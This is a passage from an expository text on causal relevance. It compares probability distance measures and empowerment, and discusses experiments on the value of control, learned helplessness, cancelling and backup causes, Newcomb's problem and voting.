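A trial with only 50 fires in each group has about a one in three chance of detecting the difference between 0.35 and 0.50, so it would usually find no significant effect even though extra engines save 15 houses in every hundred. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, warns biologists against treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. An ordinary p-value can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no difference but never for it.

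A confidence interval is more informative than a significance test because it shows which effects remain plausible. Suppose the brigade loses 40 of 100 houses when it sends many engines and 44 of 100 when it sends few. The difference is 4 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 10 points in favour of few engines to 18 points in favour of many. The difference is not statistically significant, but a large effect is still plausible.

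To show that an effect is small, the investigator can use an *equivalence test*. Before the trial, the investigator chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Suppose the brigade chooses 5 percentage points and then loses 840 of 2,000 houses with many engines and 860 of 2,000 with few. The 90% confidence interval, which corresponds to an equivalence test at the 5% level, runs from 1.6 points in favour of few engines to 3.6 in favour of many. Since the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero, the brigade can conclude that any effect is too small to matter.

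This still doesn't prove that the operations are causally irrelevant, because the definition counts any difference, however small. An experiment can provide strong evidence of relevance, but if it finds no effect, it can only limit how large the effect might be. Claiming that the effect is exactly zero requires knowing something about the mechanism, such as that somebody has cut the wire to the lamp.

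Bounding the size of an effect usually takes more data than detecting one. A trial with 167 fires in each group estimates the difference to within about 10 percentage points. Estimating it to within 5 takes about 734 in each group. Naqvi and colleagues therefore recommend that studies measuring the size of an effect choose their sample size based on the desired width of the interval.

Outcome variables with many possible values are harder still, because the investigator has to bound the difference for every event at once. Zhu and colleagues use a general bound that applies here. With 1,000 cases of each operation and 20 possible outcomes, the investigator can be 95% confident that the true total variation distance is no more than about 0.19 above the observed one. With two possible outcomes, the margin falls to 0.11.

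## Measuring how far the distributions differ

Suppose a machine has two buttons, and each one drops a ball into one of three trays that stand in a row, one metre apart. Button A sends the ball to the left tray with probability 0.7 and to the middle tray with probability 0.3. Button B sends it to the middle tray with probability 0.3 and to the right tray with probability 0.7. From left to right, the outcome distributions are

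P_A = (0.7, 0.3, 0) and P_B = (0, 0.3, 0.7)

The buttons are clearly causally relevant to where the ball lands. But the size of the difference depends on the measure, and common measures give anything from zero to infinity:

| Measure | Value here | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0, if the left and right trays hold equal prizes | How much more does one operation yield on average? |
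| Total variation distance | 0.7 | How much can switching operations change the probability of any one event? |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | Infinite | How strong is the evidence, on average, that one operation produced the outcome and not the other? |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.7 bits | How much information does an outcome give about which of two equally likely operations produced it? |
| Wasserstein distance | 1.4 metres | How far must probability move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other? |
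| Empowerment | 0.7 bits | How much information can the choice of operation transmit to the outcome? |

### Averages and probabilities

If the trays hold $2, $1 and $2, each button yields 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = $1.70 on average, so the difference in means is zero. Someone who only wants money has no reason to prefer either button, but someone who wants the ball in the left tray does. If the prize on the right rises to $3, button B is worth $0.70 more than A, although both buttons work as before. A zero difference in means therefore shows only that the operations have the same average value on the scale used.

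The other measures compare the whole distributions. Park and Zhou call the result a "distributional treatment effect", whatever the distance measure.

With finitely many outcomes, total variation distance is half the sum of the differences in their probabilities:

TV = ½ (|0.7 − 0| + |0.3 − 0.3| + |0 − 0.7|) = 0.7

The total variation distance (TV) determines how well an observer can guess which button was pressed. Suppose a coin toss decides the button and the observer sees only the tray. The ball lands in the left or right tray 70% of the time, which identifies the button, and in the middle tray 30% of the time, which leaves an even guess. The observer can therefore name the button correctly 85% of the time. In general, the best guess is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) gives another interpretation. If both buttons used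 the same random draw, they could send the ball to the same tray on at most 30% of draws, and the total variation distance is the remaining 70%. Gibbs and Su also warn that some authors define the distance as twice this figure.

Total variation distance is easy to interpret because it is a difference in probability, but it can mislead because it treats all outcomes as equally important and equally far apart. For example, the distance between a harmless button and one that raises the probability of a fatal explosion from 0 to 0.001 is only 0.001. If one button always moves the ball a millimetre further than another, and the investigator records positions exactly, the distance between them is 1, the largest possible value.

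### Measures of information

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from P_A to P_B is

D(P_A ‖ P_B) = Σ P_A(w) log₂ [P_A(w) / P_B(w)]

The ratio is how many times more likely an outcome is under A than under B, and the formula averages its logarithm over the outcomes that A produces. Button B never sends the ball to the left tray, so a ball there is conclusive evidence for A. The logarithm for that outcome is infinite, which makes the average infinite too.

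The divergence can be infinite even when the effect is tiny. If A sent the ball left once in a million presses and to the middle otherwise, while B always sent it to the middle, D(P_A ‖ P_B) would be infinite. Finite values also depend heavily on rare outcomes. Suppose each button sometimes misfires, so that the distributions are (0.69, 0.30, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.30, 0.69). The divergence is then 4.2 bits. If the misfires have probability 0.001 instead, and each button's favoured tray gains the other 0.009, the divergence rises to 6.6 bits, while the total variation distance only rises from 0.68 to 0.698. Estimating such small probabilities well takes a very large sample.

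The direction of the comparison matters too. Suppose a third button, C, always sends the ball to the middle. D(P_C ‖ P_A) is 1.7 bits, but D(P_A ‖ P_C) is infinite. This measure adds up over independent repetitions, so ten presses provide ten times as much evidence on average as one. That makes it useful for questions about how quickly evidence accumulates.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the infinities by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (0.35, 0.3, 0.35):

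JS = ½ D(P_A ‖ M) + ½ D(P_B ‖ M)

The left tray is twice as likely under A as under M, which counts as one bit, and the middle tray is equally likely under both, which counts as zero, so D(P_A ‖ M) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 bits. D(P_B ‖ M) is also 0.7 bits, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average of the two, is 0.7 bits. Swapping A and B does not change the divergence, and it cannot exceed 1 bit for two operations.

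LuValle and colleagues point out that a randomised experiment with two equally likely arms measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS). In their cellular automata, a fair coin U determines whether they flip a cell or leave it alone, and R is the response elsewhere. The *mutual information* between U and R is the average amount, in bits, by which seeing R reduces uncertainty about U. It equals the average, weighted by each arm's probability, of the Kullback-Leibler divergence of R's distribution in that arm from its distribution over the whole experiment. Because the coin is fair, each arm has weight one half and the overall distribution is the plain average of the two arms' distributions, which gives the formula for JS.

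In the button example, the Jensen-Shannon divergence equals the total variation distance only because every outcome either identifies the button or gives no information about it. It is usually smaller, and for small effects it shrinks roughly with the square of the difference in probability. In the fire brigade example, the total variation distance is 0.15 but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is only 0.017 bits, so a reader who saw only the divergence could easily dismiss the effect.

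The divergence also doesn't measure how much of the world an operation affects. LuValle and colleagues note that a flipped cell can change many others, but those changes together carry at most one bit about whether the flip occurred. Adding up the information in each cell would count the same bit many times.

Simoes and colleagues study a related quantity, *causal information gain*, which is how much an intervention reduces uncertainty about the outcome compared with the undisturbed system. It can be negative, as in the earlier example of the coin and the light, where it is −1 bit even though the two forced operations give the same distribution. Causal information gain therefore cannot replace comparing the operations with each other.

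### Distance between outcomes

The Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart the outcomes are. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of sand spread over the trays, the distance is the least total movement needed to turn the first pile into the second, where movement is the fraction of sand moved times how far it moves. Here, 70% of the sand must move two metres from the left tray to the right one, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 metres.

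The Wasserstein distance is useful when a small shift matters less than a large one. It can be tiny when the total variation distance is large, and vice versa. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives an example in which one distribution always gives 0, while the other gives n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. If n is 1,000 and outcomes are measured in metres, the total variation distance is 0.001, but the Wasserstein distance is 1 metre. A second example compares a uniform distribution along a one-metre line with one whose density rises and falls in n waves. With 100 waves, the total variation distance is about 0.32, but the Wasserstein distance is 1.6 millimetres, because probability only has to move from each peak to the nearby troughs.

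The Wasserstein distance depends on the distances the investigator assigns between outcomes. If the middle tray were moved to one end, so that the left and right trays stood next to each other, the Wasserstein distance between the buttons would fall to 0.7 metres, while the total variation distance and the divergences would stay the same. For outcomes such as colours or diagnoses, there may be no natural distance. Rare extreme outcomes can also dominate the Wasserstein distance, as in the first example, which makes it difficult to estimate from a small sample.

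An investigator can use any of these measures except the difference in means to decide whether two operations differ at all, because each of the others is zero only if the distributions coincide. The clearest way to report the size of an effect is usually to give the probabilities themselves and the total variation distance, adding the Wasserstein distance or the difference in means if the outcomes have a meaningful scale. Gibbs and Su show that the choice of measure can change whether a sequence of distributions appears to approach a limit.

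### Empowerment

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two operations and treats them as equally likely. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, covers any number of feasible operations and uses whichever probabilities of choosing them transmit the most information. Let P_a be the outcome distribution under do(a), p(a) the probability of choosing a, and P̄ the average of the P_a with weights p(a). Then

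empowerment = max over p of Σ p(a) D(P_a ‖ P̄)

The sum is the mutual information between operation and outcome when the choice is random. In the two-button example, the choice can be determined from the tray 70% of the time, and the tray gives no information about it otherwise, so the mutual information is 0.7 times the entropy of the choice. This is 0.33 bits if a person presses A 90% of the time, and at most 0.7 bits, when the person presses each button half the time.

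Adding button C, which always sends the ball to the middle, raises empowerment to 0.88 bits. Adding a second copy of A would not change it. Likewise, a panel with one live button and ninety-nine dead ones gives its user 1 bit of empowerment if the live button always works. Without noise, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can produce.

The calculation has to use interventional distributions. In the records of the rain dancer who dances only on cloudy mornings, dancing and rain have a mutual information of 0.35 bits, but the dancer's empowerment over the rain is zero. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) notes that people's intentional actions often meet the conditions for an intervention. When they do, people can discover causes by looking for actions that carry a lot of information about outcomes.

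### Zero empowerment and causal irrelevance

Empowerment is zero exactly when every feasible operation gives the same outcome distribution. The proof uses the fact that the Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions. To see why, take natural logarithms, which change only the units, and note that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Summing over the outcomes that are possible under P,

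−D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) ln [Q(w)/P(w)] ≤ Σ [Q(w) − P(w)] ≤ 0

The last step holds because P sums to 1 over these outcomes and Q sums to at most 1. If D is zero, both inequalities must be equalities, so Q(w) = P(w) for every outcome with P(w) > 0. These probabilities add up to 1, so Q is zero for every other outcome.

If every feasible operation gives the same distribution, P̄ equals that distribution for every choice of p, so every term D(P_a ‖ P̄) is zero. The mutual information is therefore zero for every p, and so is its maximum.

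Conversely, suppose two feasible operations, a and a′, give different distributions, and let the agent choose each with probability one half. Then P̄ is the average of P_a and P_a′, so it differs from both, and both divergences are positive. This way of choosing therefore transmits a positive amount of information. Empowerment is the maximum over all ways of choosing, so it is positive too. Hence an agent's empowerment over an outcome variable is positive exactly when its operations are causally relevant to that variable.

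*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes the same quantity geometrically. It proves that empowerment is the radius of the smallest ball containing all the distributions over future states that an agent's policies can reach, with distance measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. For the two buttons, the centre of the ball is M, and both distributions lie 0.7 bits from it. The radius is zero only if all the reachable distributions are identical.

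### What empowerment leaves out

Empowerment describes what an agent could do, which may differ from what it does. Ji and colleagues distinguish *potential* empowerment, the most information that any way of acting could transmit, from *effective* empowerment, the information that a particular way of acting transmits. A person who always presses A has a potential empowerment of 0.7 bits and an effective empowerment of zero. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) similarly uses the maximising policy to score a situation, not to predict behaviour.

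That paper also notes that a channel's capacity describes its performance over many uses. Over 1,000 presses, someone with a suitable code could send a message of nearly 700 bits with little risk of error. On a single press, an observer either learns which button it was or learns nothing.

Empowerment also doesn't measure how much the outcomes matter. An agent that can place a grain of sand in any of 1,024 distinguishable positions within a millimetre has 10 bits of empowerment, while an agent that can open or shut a floodgate has 1 bit. Ji and colleagues prove that when states are continuous and nearby states have similar rewards, empowerment can grow without limit while the benefit of choosing between the options becomes arbitrarily small.

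For worlds with finitely many states, Ji and colleagues prove a guarantee in the other direction. Suppose the prize in each tray comes independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 3, and a person sees the prizes before choosing a button. The theorem implies that the person will win at least 0.24 on average, while the actual average is 0.68. But the theorem can rank situations incorrectly. In one of the paper's examples, two reliable options transmit more information than three unreliable ones, although the three lead to higher average rewards. The guarantee also fails if rewards tend to vary only among states the agent cannot control.

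### Experiments on preferences for control

The probabilities in the button example come from a gambling task in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control* (Mistry and Liljeholm, 2016), which tested whether people prefer situations in which their choices make a difference. Mistry and Liljeholm define *instrumental divergence* as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the outcome distributions of the available actions. In their first experiment, 24 students learned how often each of four imaginary slot machines paid out tokens of three colours. In each of 36 rounds, they chose one of two "rooms" and then played six times on the two machines in it. The divergence was zero in rooms where the two machines had the same distribution and 0.7 bits in rooms where the distributions differed.

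In the most important rounds, all the machines were worth $1.70 per play and had equally uncertain outcomes. The students still chose the room with dissimilar machines significantly more often than chance, and the effect was large, about one standard deviation. They earned about the same in both kinds of room, though the money was imaginary.

In some other rounds, the identical machines were worth $2.30 each, while the different machines averaged $1.95. The students chose between the rooms at roughly chance levels, which Mistry and Liljeholm interpret as giving up money for control. But one of the two different machines was also worth $2.30, so a student could choose that room without giving up any money by playing that machine every time.

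The students also had a practical reason to prefer different machines. The token values changed every few rounds, always after the students had committed to a room, and only those whose room had different machines could respond by switching. Mistry and Liljeholm acknowledge that the preference might weaken or disappear if the values stayed fixed. The experiment is good evidence that people are sensitive to differences between outcome distributions, but weaker evidence that they value control for its own sake.

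The students might also have liked variety, since rooms with different machines offered three colours of token and the others only two. In the second experiment, also with 24 students, they chose each time between a room they would play themselves and one in which a computer would alternate between the machines. The computer would produce at least as much variety, but the student would have no control. Students chose the room with different machines more often when they would play it themselves than when the computer would (p = 0.025). When the computer would play it, they chose at chance.

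That last result could reflect a preference for variety and a preference for playing that cancel out. A further comparison avoids this problem because both rooms offered the same variety. Students preferred to play for themselves more strongly when both rooms had different machines than when both had identical ones (p = 0.039). This suggests that students were interested in control, although the sample was small and the p-value was close to the usual threshold.

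The second experiment also shows that a difference between distributions is not enough to establish an agent's control. The two machines' outcome distributions differ by 0.7 bits no matter who chooses between them. When the computer chooses, selecting a machine is not one of the student's feasible operations, so the student's empowerment in the room is zero.

Giovanni and Liljeholm (2026), in *Substance use and the value of control*, used a similar task with 133 adults who had used stimulants, opioids, alcohol or sedatives. The participants made 48 choices between rooms and learned what the colours were worth only after each choice. By design, rooms with greater control did not have higher expected payoffs. People who had not used a substance for at least three months tended to prefer rooms that combined free choice with different outcome distributions, but people who had used it within the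 past month did not. In separate analyses of each substance, this difference was statistically clear only for stimulants such as cocaine and amphetamine. Length of abstinence was not related to how well participants used the controllable rooms to earn money, so the groups seem to differ in how much they valued control rather than how well they exercised it.

The study compared different people at one point in time. Stopping drug use may restore the value people place on control, but people who value control more may also find it easier to stop. Many participants had used several substances, and Giovanni and Liljeholm relied on participants' own reports of when they last used drugs.

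### The yoked design

A classic experiment on animals varied control while keeping the outcomes the same. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, placed dogs in a harness and gave them 64 electric shocks. Eight dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Eight "yoked" dogs received shocks of matching length, but pressing the panel did nothing. Another eight received no shocks in the harness. The next day, each dog had ten trials in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier:

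| Experience in the harness | Average failures to escape in ten trials | Dogs that failed at least nine times |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks the dog could stop | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| The same shocks without control | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

In the 1967 experiment, the yoked dogs received shocks that lasted as long as the escape group's average on that trial, though later accounts often describe each yoked dog as the partner of one dog that could escape. In *From helplessness to controllability*, Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) describe later experiments that match individual rats. One rat turns a wheel to end the shock to its tail, which also ends the shock to its partner, whose own wheel has no effect.

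A record of the shocks alone cannot show which animal had control, because control depends on what would have happened if the animal had acted otherwise. If an animal with control presses, the shock is more likely to end soon than if it doesn't press, while for its yoked partner the two probabilities are equal. Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, use this comparison to define control. A response controls an outcome if the outcome's probability given the response differs from its probability without the response. An outcome is uncontrollable if the two are equal for every response the animal can make. These are ordinary conditional probabilities, not interventional ones. This is not a serious problem in the harness, because the experimenters built the mechanism that ends the shock and know what it responds to.

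Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs stopped trying because they had learned that nothing they did mattered. Baratta and colleagues now think the opposite is closer to the truth. On their account, prolonged shock causes passivity by itself, by strongly activating certain serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem. They think animals that detect control are protected because the prefrontal cortex then inhibits those cells. *Dissociation in Effective Treatment and Behavioral Phenotype* reports another suggestion, that the harm comes from being unable to predict the shocks. Control doesn't change every effect of shock. Baratta and colleagues note that stress hormones rise by the same amount in animals with and without control.

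These disagreements concern how animals detect control and how it affects them. Whether an animal had control depends only on the apparatus, and an experimenter could check this by pressing the panel during a shock to see whether the shock stopped.

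## When equal distributions hide an effect

In the harness, equal probabilities meant that the yoked dogs had no control over the shocks. But two operations can give the same outcome distribution even when the choice between them affects what happens. Chance can hide the effect, the investigator can intervene too late, two effects can cancel, or a backup can produce the same result if the first cause is absent. A different comparison can usually reveal the effect, but it requires more knowledge and often answers a different question.

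### The hidden coin

Many staircases have one lamp and two switches, one at each end. Suppose the lamp is lit when the switches are in different positions and dark when they are in the same position, a relation called *exclusive-or*. Someone downstairs can set the lower switch up or down but cannot see the lamp or the upper switch, which is equally likely to be up or down, like a fair coin. Then

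P(lit | do(up)) = 0.5 and P(lit | do(down)) = 0.5

The operations are causally irrelevant to the lamp in this context, and the person's empowerment over it is zero. Yet each time, choosing the other position would have reversed the lamp's state. LuValle and colleagues describe an abstract version of this case, in which the operation and the outcome share no information, but the two operations always have different outcomes if the coin is held fixed. The chaotic map discussed earlier hides an effect in a similar way.

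The effect disappears only if the coin is exactly fair. If the upper switch is down 80% of the time, do(up) lights the lamp with probability 0.8 and do(down) with probability 0.2, so the total variation distance is 0.6. Kořenek, Sanda and Hlinka (2025), in *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy*, calculate that one input of an exclusive-or carries 0.28 bits of information about the result when the other input has this bias.

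If the coin is fair, no experiment on the lower switch alone can reveal the effect. Suppose an electrician disconnects the lower switch, so the lamp depends only on the upper one. The lamp is still lit half the time whichever position the lower switch is in. The two wirings therefore give identical interventional distributions, although the person's choice changes every outcome in the original wiring and none after the disconnection. In a computer simulation, an investigator can distinguish them by repeating a run with the same random numbers and the other operation. On a real staircase, somebody has to look at the upper switch or hold it still. If the context specifies that the upper switch is down, do(up) always lights the lamp and do(down) never does, so the operations are relevant.

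If the person downstairs can see the upper switch, the investigator can compare policies instead of fixed operations. Setting the lower switch to match the upper one always leaves the lamp dark, and setting it to the opposite position always lights it. The distance between these two policies' outcome distributions is 1, even though the distance for the two fixed operations is 0. Comparing policies reveals the effect only if the agent knows the upper switch's position. If the person cannot see that switch, every policy they could follow lights the lamp half the time.

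### Comparing with undisturbed behaviour

If the person can see the upper switch and always chooses "mismatch", the staircase works like the earlier example of the agent who follows a coin. Forcing the lower switch into either position lowers the probability of light from 1 to 0.5, so comparing the two forced positions with each other shows no difference.

Simoes and colleagues define X as having a *total causal effect* on Y if some intervention on X changes the distribution of Y from its undisturbed form. Kořenek and colleagues attribute the same definition to Pearl. By that definition, the lower switch has a total causal effect on the lamp, although the operations are causally irrelevant by the definition used here.

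A useful extra test compares the lamp's distribution under each forced operation with its distribution under undisturbed behaviour. If the operation never made any difference to the lamp, forcing it would not change the lamp's distribution. A change therefore shows that the operation matters in at least some circumstances, provided that the investigator disturbed nothing else. The test also detects any difference between forced operations, because if two of them give different distributions, at least one must differ from the undisturbed distribution.

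However, the size of the change depends on the agent's current habits as well as on what its operations can do. If the same person tossed a coin to set the switch, the undisturbed lamp would be lit half the time and the extra test would show no change.

### A casino that exploits its customers' habits

An agent can sometimes make use of a hidden variable without knowing what it is. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino with two slot machines. Which machine a gambler prefers depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machine's lights are blinking, though the gamblers don't realise this. The casino has built machines that detect both, and it has set them to pay out less often to gamblers who follow their preference. The payout rates imply these chances of winning:

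| How the gambler comes to play | Probability of winning |
|---|---|
| An inspector assigns machine 1 | 0.30 |
| An inspector assigns machine 2 | 0.30 |
| The gambler plays the preferred machine | 0.15 |
| The gambler plays the other machine | 0.45 |

The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. When inspectors assign players to the two machines at random, both machines pay out at exactly that rate, but customers who choose for themselves win half as often. The choice of machine looks irrelevant because random assignment mixes players who get the machine they prefer with players who get the other one.

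Recording each gambler's inclination before assigning a machine at random reveals the effect. Among gamblers inclined towards machine 1, machine 1 pays out 15% of the time and machine 2 pays out 45%. The inclination is now part of the context, and it is informative because it depends on the same hidden variables as the payout.

Bareinboim and colleagues simulated rounds of 1,000 plays. A standard learning algorithm that ignored the inclination did no better than guessing and fell about 150 wins short of the best possible play. An algorithm that used the inclination fell 11 wins short, and one that also started with records of ordinary customers' wins fell about 1 short. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to sequences of decisions.

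This method requires an agent that chooses before acting, and an investigator who can learn that choice without changing it. A gambler who has to announce a preference may start to think about it, and the announced preference may then depend less on the drink and the lights.

### Acts and dispositions in Newcomb's problem

Forcing an operation can also fail to show an effect that comes from the agent's disposition to perform it, before the operation takes place. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in the opaque box if and only if they predicted that the agent would take only that box.

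Suppose half of the people who face this choice are disposed to take one box and half to take both, and the predictor is 99% accurate for each group. If people act on their dispositions, the opaque box is full for 99% of those who take one box and 1% of those who take both. If an experimenter forces the act after the prediction, the box is full with probability 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5 whichever act the experimenter chooses. If the experimenter instead changes people's dispositions before the prediction, and the predictor detects the change, the figures are 0.99 and 0.01 again:

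| What the experimenter does | Probability that the box is full, one box | Probability that the box is full, both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Only observes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Forces the act after the prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sets the disposition before the prediction | 0.99 | 0.01 |

*Causal decision theory* recommends the act with the best causal effect, so it uses the second row. The contents of the box are already settled, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever they are. *Functional decision theory*, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), recommends choosing as if one were deciding the output of one's decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in the predictor's model of the agent. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents this as an intervention on the agent's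 decision rule, which corresponds to the third row. A one-box rule yields 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and a two-box rule yields 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) objects that causal decision theorists treat their own act as if nothing had caused it. They cut the link between act and disposition, although the predictor relied on that link. Causal decision theorists reply that cutting the link is correct, because by the time the agent chooses, neither the disposition the predictor examined nor the prediction can change.

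*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends the causal view by starting from a less controversial case, the smoking lesion. A genetic lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Almost everyone agrees that someone who enjoys smoking has no reason to stop. In the second case, the lesion affects the rule by which people decide, rather than their desires. The third case is a version of Newcomb's problem in which everybody receives the same prediction, and the fourth is the standard problem. The paper's challenge to anyone who rejects the causal answer in the fourth case is to say where the series first goes wrong. This is fair, but functional decision theorists could point to the last step. They care whether the prediction depends on the agent's own decision procedure, and it doesn't if everybody receives the same prediction.

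How far the disposition affects the prediction is an empirical matter, and the predictor's accuracy does not settle it. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, considers a policy-maker who could teach a whole population one decision theory or another. Let Δ be the amount by which teaching causal decision theory, rather than a theory that recommends one box, raises the probability that the predictor expects people to take both. Causal decision theory then gives people more money on average if

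Δ < x / z

where x is the small sum and z the large one. With $1,000 and $1 million, the threshold is 0.001. In the table Δ is 0.98, so teaching people to take one box is far better. But a predictor who relied only on age, sex and education could be accurate while people kept their present habits, and would not notice if a course changed their dispositions. Then Δ would be 0, and the course would cost each person $1,000.

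The definition of causal relevance gives a clear answer for each intervention because the intervention's timing is specified. Taking one box after the prediction is irrelevant to whether the opaque box is full. Adopting a disposition before the prediction is relevant if the predictor detects dispositions and the agent can change its own. Even a causal decision theorist would accept a binding commitment to take one box if the offer came early enough, since the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the opaque box. The two theories differ on which comparison should guide a choice made after the prediction, and the definition does not settle that.

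The effect of a disposition is harder to test than the effect of an act. An experimenter can assign acts at random, as long as the predictor cannot foresee the assignments. But to test a disposition, the experimenter has to get people to adopt assigned decision rules, which may change other things about those people.

Functional decision theory also needs distributions that nobody knows how to measure. Suppose two copies of a program play a game in which each can cooperate or defect. Changing how one copy runs doesn't affect the other. But functional decision theorists ask what would happen if the program itself gave a different output wherever it ran, which would change both copies' moves. MacDermott and colleagues call this a *logical* intervention and acknowledge that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to discover its effects from observation and experiment.

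### Effects that cancel

In an example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, contraceptive pills raise the risk of thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot, but they also prevent pregnancy, which raises the same risk. Suppose the risk is 0.01 for a woman who neither takes the pill nor becomes pregnant. The pill adds 0.02 and pregnancy adds 0.1. Without the pill 20% of women become pregnant, and with it none do. These figures are invented, and much higher than the real risks. Then

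P(thrombosis | do(pill)) = 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03

P(thrombosis | do(no pill)) = 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.03

A perfect trial would find no difference in thrombosis rates, even though the pill substantially changes individual women's risk. It triples the risk from 0.01 to 0.03 for the 80% who would not become pregnant even without it, and reduces the risk from 0.11 to 0.03 for the other 20%. *Multivariate Causal Models*, a chapter of the textbook by Peters and colleagues, gives the general rule. One variable can have a total causal effect on another only if a chain of causes leads from the first to the second, but such a chain doesn't guarantee a total effect.

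To isolate the pill's direct effect, an investigator can hold pregnancy fixed. If nobody in the trial can become pregnant, the risk of thrombosis is 0.03 with the pill and 0.01 without it. Running the original trial and then leaving out the women who became pregnant would make the pill look safer than it is. Younger women are more likely to become pregnant and less likely to have a thrombosis, so the women who remained in the group without the pill would be older on average than those in the group with it.

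An investigator can sometimes choose operations that differ along only one causal path. In a drug trial, taking any pill may improve a patient's chances because the patient expects it to help. If the drug's chemistry did equal harm, comparing the drug with no treatment would show no difference. Comparing it with a placebo would reveal the harm, because both groups would have the same expectations. If taking the placebo is among the feasible operations, the operations are already relevant under the definition, because only one pair needs to have different outcome distributions.

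Exact cancellation is rare when it depends on coincidence. If 21% of women became pregnant without the pill instead of 20%, the risk of thrombosis would be 0.031 without the pill and 0.03 with it, and the pill would be causally relevant to thrombosis. But a trial would need about 460,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, so near-cancellation is almost as much of a problem in practice as exact cancellation.

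Control systems cancel effects by design. If a room has a heater with a thermostat, opening a window may hardly change the temperature because the heater compensates. Measuring the heater's fuel use as well as the temperature would reveal the effect, just as recording pregnancies would in the trial of the pill.

Kořenek and colleagues find it contradictory that a variable can have a direct effect without a total one. They propose that a variable has a direct effect only if changing it alters the outcome's distribution no matter which other variables are held fixed, including when none are. By this rule, neither staircase switch is a cause of the light by itself, but the pair is. This describes the staircase reasonably well, since only the two positions together give any information about the light. But the same rule would imply that Hesslow's pill has no direct effect on thrombosis, which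 is hard to accept when the pill triples the risk for most women. The rule would also count the lower switch as a cause by itself if the upper one were down even slightly more often than up.

### Backup causes

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a standard example in which Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it. Billy also has a rock and would have thrown it if Suzy had not. The bottle therefore shatters with probability 1 whether Suzy throws or not.

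This is the right answer if the question is whether Suzy can control whether the bottle breaks, because nothing she does with her rock will save it. But it leaves out that her rock broke the bottle. An investigator can reveal this by restraining Billy, so that the bottle breaks if and only if Suzy throws. However, this shows what Suzy's throw can do without a backup, not what difference it makes when Billy is there. A finer outcome variable, such as whose rock hit the bottle or exactly when it broke, would also distinguish the operations without interfering with Billy.

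The more general repair is to ask what caused this particular outcome on this particular occasion. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an influential definition of such an *actual cause*, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a later version of it. The event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- Both X = x and the outcome occurred.
- For some set of other variables, the outcome would not have occurred if X had taken a different value while those variables kept the values they actually had.
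- X contains nothing superfluous. If X consists of several variables, no smaller selection of them meets the first two conditions.

Suzy's throw meets the second condition if one holds fixed that Billy did not throw, because the bottle would then have survived without her throw. The third condition excludes irrelevant additions. For example, dropping a lit cigarette may cause a fire, but the combination of dropping it and sneezing is not a cause, because dropping the cigarette is enough.

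An operation can be an actual cause without being causally relevant, as with Suzy's throw. Conversely, a treatment that raises the chance of recovery is causally relevant to recovery, even though it causes no recovery in a patient who stays ill. Finding actual causes takes more information than comparing distributions, because the investigator has to know what happened and how each variable would have responded to the others on that occasion.

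### Votes and degrees of responsibility

In a crowd, every member can act as a backup for the others. If an odd number of people vote yes or no and the majority wins, one person's vote changes the result only when the others are tied. If the others vote at random, switching one vote from no to yes raises the probability of a yes result by 0.5 among 3 voters, 0.25 among 11 and about 0.08 among 101. Each voter's operation is causally relevant, but its effect is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. The effect shrinks much faster when the others are more likely to vote one way. If each of the other 100 voters says yes with probability 0.6, switching one vote changes the probability of a yes result by only about 0.01.

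Suppose all 11 members of a group vote yes, and the context for each voter includes how the others voted. If any one vote changed, yes would still win 10 to 1, so no individual voter's operations are relevant to the result, even though the 11 votes together decided it.

Changing several votes at once reveals the effect. If any six people had voted no, the motion would have failed by 6 to 5. Treating those six as a single agent makes their joint operations relevant, but it doesn't show what each member contributed. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, any six of the yes votes together are an actual cause of the result, and no five are, so each vote is part of a cause but not a cause by itself.

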